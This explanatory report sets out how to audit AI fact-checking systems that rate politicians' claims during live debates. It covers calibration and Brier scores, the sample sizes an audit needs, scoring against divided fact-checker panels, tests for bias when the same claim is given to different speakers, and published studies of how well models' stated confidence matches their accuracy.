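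Of the 500 claims, 340 (68%) are false. A program that gave every claim a 68% chance of being false would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.218. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant answer can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains that calibration error measures only calibration, while the Brier score also penalises poor separation.

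| System | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 68% | 0 | 0.218 |
| The audited system | 0.04 | 0.212 |
| The same system, with every 90% changed to 80% | 0 | 0.208 |
| A system that rates 300 claims 90% (270 false) and 200 claims 35% (70 false) | 0 | 0.145 |

The audited system is nearly calibrated, but it beats the constant answer by so little that chance could explain the difference. Correcting its percentages takes only simple arithmetic but hardly helps. The last system in the table does better because it is better at telling false claims from accurate ones.

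The calibration error of 0.04 is also an average, so it doesn't show where the mistakes are. If the channel shows "False" only at 90% or above, viewers see 200 labels, and 40 of them are false accusations. At the earlier nine-to-one weighting, the 200 labels cause more than twice as much harm as they prevent. The other 300 claims lower the average but never appear on screen, so an auditor should report the error for displayed labels separately.

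### How many claims an audit needs

To estimate a rate of about 90% to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865 claims.

All 865 claims have to be ones that the system rated about 90%. Only 40% of the rated claims in the example above are in that group, so the auditor would need about 2,160 rated claims. Verum Signal averaged 48 per debate, so this would take 45 debates, and the company covered 25 in its whole autumn season. For a margin of 5 points, the auditor would need only 139 claims in the group, which would take seven to eight debates.

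A small audit can still detect a large shortfall in accuracy. With 200 claims, the 80% in the example has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a true rate of 90% is very unlikely. But a handful of debates would not be enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 86%.

The formula also assumes that each claim is an independent test. If a candidate repeats the crime sentence in six debates and the system makes the same mistake each time, the auditor learns about as much as from one claim. The auditor would also have to restart the count whenever the company switched models.

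Checking claims takes a lot of work. Arya and colleagues hired seven professionals, who checked 174 claims in six days. At that pace, they would need about 30 days to check 865.

### Scoring against a divided panel

Fact-checkers often disagree about what a sentence means or which figures to use. Suppose two panel members judge the crime sentence false, one judges it accurate, and the system had forecast a 90% chance that it was false. If the auditor takes the majority verdict as the truth, the system's squared error is 0.01, which is nearly perfect. If the auditor scores the forecast against each member's verdict and averages the results, the error is 0.277. A forecast of 67% would score 0.222 by this method, the lowest possible error for this claim.

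Scoring a system against the fact-checkers' majority verdict rewards it for confident ratings of claims that divide experts. Averaging their verdicts is fairer when the sentence is ambiguous, but it penalises a system that was right if one fact-checker disagreed only because they missed a document. A second panel can usually tell whether the sentence was ambiguous or the fact-checker missed something. An auditor should publish both scores, along with a separate score for claims on which the fact-checkers all agreed.

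The auditor should also show how well each fact-checker predicts the others' answers. Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers who agreed with each other only 59% of the time, so a target of 90% agreement would make no sense there.

### Looking good on easy claims

A company could improve its scores without improving its software by rating more claims that nobody disputes. Suppose the audited system kept its original verdicts but also rated 500 statements such as "This is our second debate", gave each a 0% chance of being false, and was right every time. Its calibration error would halve to 0.02 and its Brier score to 0.106. A constant answer would now score 0.224, so the system would seem more than twice as good as a constant answer.

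Alternatively, the company could abstain on anything hard. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested four set-ups of GPT-5.4 on 95 claims. One could answer "uncertain" and did so six times. It answered the other 89 claims and got two wrong, for an accuracy of 97.8%. A version that searched the web answered all 95 claims and also got two wrong, so abstaining did not reduce the number of errors compared with that version.

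A rating service should therefore publish its accuracy along with the share of checkable claims it rated. The auditor should also score abstentions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of four-choice questions, counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refused most often on hard questions. For live ratings, the auditor could treat an abstention as a forecast that the claim is false, with a probability equal to the overall share of false claims, which is 68% in the example. This should apply only when the panel finds that the evidence available during the speech could have settled the claim. Otherwise, abstaining is correct and should not lower the service's score.

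### Results by party, topic, accent and language

An average over all claims can hide a system that works badly for one group of speakers, so the auditor should publish the share of each party's accurate claims that the system wrongly rated false. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% with reasonable reliability takes about 430 accurate claims from each party. If each candidate in a two-person debate makes 24 rated claims and 80% are accurate, the auditor would need about 22 debates, and that sample would probably be too small to compare topics as well.

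Judging a system's accuracy on a single speaker is even harder, because some speakers have few checked claims. By September 2024, PolitiFact (2024) had checked 1,050 claims by Donald Trump and 55 by Kamala Harris. If a system rated 90% of each speaker's claims correctly, the margin of error would be 2 percentage points for Trump and 8 for Harris.

Accent mostly affects the transcript. The auditor can ask people with different accents to record the same sentences. Because the claims stay the same, any change in the verdict comes from the speech recognition. If the software drops the word "violent" more often for some speakers, it will also check their claims against the wrong figures more often.

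The auditor needs a separate sample for each language. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, then deliberately damaged the evidence. Misleading edits cut the English accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 80% to 17%, and losses were larger in languages with less training data. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much of the gap. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) found that models separated true from false statements poorly in languages with less training data, so even good calibration figures were less useful there.

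### Giving the same claim to different speakers

In a speaker-swap test, the auditor gives the system the same claim several times and changes only the speaker's name or party. The auditor first has to replace a phrase like "since my opponent became mayor" with one like "since 2019", because otherwise changing the speaker would change the claim. Claims like "I voted against the bill" can't be used because their truth depends on who said them.

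The auditor should first repeat each claim under the same name, because some models give different answers to identical input. Suppose the auditor then runs 300 claims twice, once under a Republican's name and once under a Democrat's. The system rates 12 claims false only for the Republican and 3 false only for the Democrat. If the names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the auditor would have good reason to look further. This test needs far fewer claims than a comparison between parties, because each claim is compared with itself.

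Source labels can greatly change a model's ratings. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how far four models agreed with statements attributed to people from different countries. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an extreme case in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% with no source to 0% when the source was "a person from China". These ratings measured agreement with political opinions, so source labels might affect fact-checking verdicts less.

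AlDahoul and Zaki tested models on 552 politically neutral claims, labelling the people who posted them as proud Democrats or proud Republicans. Further training made two models more inclined to doubt the Republicans than the Democrats and had the opposite effect on a third. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

Models may also recognise a speaker whose name the auditor has removed. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that strong models can identify an author from a single piece of writing, and famous debate lines are probably easier to attribute. The auditor should therefore include newly written claims that no politician has made.

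### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

Several studies since 2025 have tested whether the confidence percentages language models state match how often they are right. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that models were heavily overconfident when they judged claims from memory. The calibration error was 0.235 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of claims and 0.394 for GPT-4o-mini on another. The team reduced these errors to 0.129 and 0.208 by measuring confidence differently. They combined the probabilities the model gave to the words "true" and "false" with a check on whether its explanations stayed consistent when it had to assume each answer in turn.

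In Yang's test, by contrast, GPT-5.4 with web search had a calibration error of only 0.0096. The model was newer, but the claims were also easy. It got 96.8% of them right without search.

Difficult questions seem to be the main problem. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured how often a model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the figure was 87% on one set of standard medical questions and 61% on specialist ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 41% on the specialist questions, which is worse than chance.

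In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it thought it could probably settle. It estimated a 62% chance of success on average and settled about 10%. Claims made during a debate are much easier to judge than open mathematical problems, but when a claim is about that afternoon's news, the model can't look up the answer either.

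Some models also state nearly the same confidence every time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify the answer a 17-year-old had written. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88% and rarely moved far from that, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. If a live broadcast showed "88% likely to be false" under every disputed claim, viewers couldn't use the figure to decide which labels to doubt.

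*BAS* (2026) compared twelve models and found that larger ones generally do better. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 fact-checked claims in 47 languages and found that small models were confident but less accurate, while large ones were more accurate but less confident. On the questions set by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the best Brier score among 15 models was 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence.

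Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident when identifying who wrote a text, and fewer than 1% of their answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Some current models can therefore give sensible confidence percentages on some tasks, but nobody has published a comparable result for claims in live speech. Percentages that are right for one debate may also be wrong for another with a different share of false claims.

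### What the public can check now

The most visible public record is a tracker that the publication Indicator launched in March 2026. For each day, it finds the post on X that drew the most fact-checking replies from Grok within 24 hours, then shows the number of requests, the majority verdict, a typical reply and any Community Notes. Mantzarlis presents it as a way to find viral misinformation and newsworthy claims.

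The tracker is useful for that, but it is not an audit because it records Grok's answers and not whether they were right. A notice on the site warns that the ratings may be inaccurate. The tracker covers only the most-queried post each day and gives no confidence levels. A majority verdict can also hide contradictions, such as those in Grok's 312 replies about the airport video. Even identifying a chatbot's verdict takes some care. In *Fact-check?*, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and agreed on 84% of them.

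Outside organisations have tested chatbots more thoroughly. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found frequent misrepresentation in every language and on every platform. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on the day's news.

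Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on ten weeks of asking leading models the same questions every day. For the first report, staff marked the answers to 22 questions and published the questions with their benchmark answers. None of the models repeated the main falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions, but some gave outdated information or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Publishing the questions lets anyone check the marking but also lets companies prepare for them. An audit of live speech avoids that problem because nobody knows the claims in advance.

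Verum Signal has a corrections page, a numbered methodology and a policy on which press conferences it covers, but its press-conference page gives no error rate. Fact-checkers also publish corrections. Lead Stories' *Corrections in November 2023* (2023) is one of its monthly lists of corrected articles, and Science Feedback's *Corrections policy* commits it to posting a prominent notice when an error changes a verdict. Corrections lists include only the errors that someone noticed. An auditor could estimate how many errors Verum Signal missed by checking a random sample of the 1,169 debate ratings it never changed.

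Lenz, a company that sells AI fact-checking, published *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a study in which five leading models from other companies rated 1,000 claims from Lenz's users. The models disagreed on 63% of the claims, though some disagreements may have been minor because the scale had five steps. Where the models disagreed, they can't all have been right, but the study doesn't show which one to trust.

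### Could anyone audit a lie detector this way?

The arithmetic would be the same for a lie detector, but the panel would have no way to establish which statements were lies. Fact-checkers can look up crime figures but not what the candidate believed while speaking. If the panel judged from the video, the audit would only compare the software with human guesses, which are barely better than chance.

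Later evidence, such as a leaked email, sometimes shows whether a speaker was lying, but it mostly exposes lies that someone was investigating and rarely confirms that a speaker was sincere. The auditor would therefore have a small, unusual set of proven lies and almost no proven honest statements. They could estimate how many of those lies the system caught, but not how many honest speakers it accused.

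An auditor could run the same clip through a lie detector with a different microphone or lighting and check whether the score changed. They could also count how often it flagged statements that the speaker certainly believes, such as their own name or the office they are running for. A system that flagged a third of these would clearly be unfit for broadcast. Even a system that flagged none might still wrongly flag honest answers to hostile questions, because answering those is much more stressful than saying your own name.

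An auditor could run a fuller test using known lies. The auditor could collect the real views of several hundred local politicians in confidence, then ask them to argue for policies they support and policies they oppose. This would give a proper calibration error and Brier score, and it would be closer to a debate than courtroom clips or game shows are. But the politicians would be lying on request with nothing to lose, and half of their statements would be lies. A good result would justify further research, but it would not show that a 90% lie score in a real debate is right 90% of the time. No audit of the debate itself could show that either.
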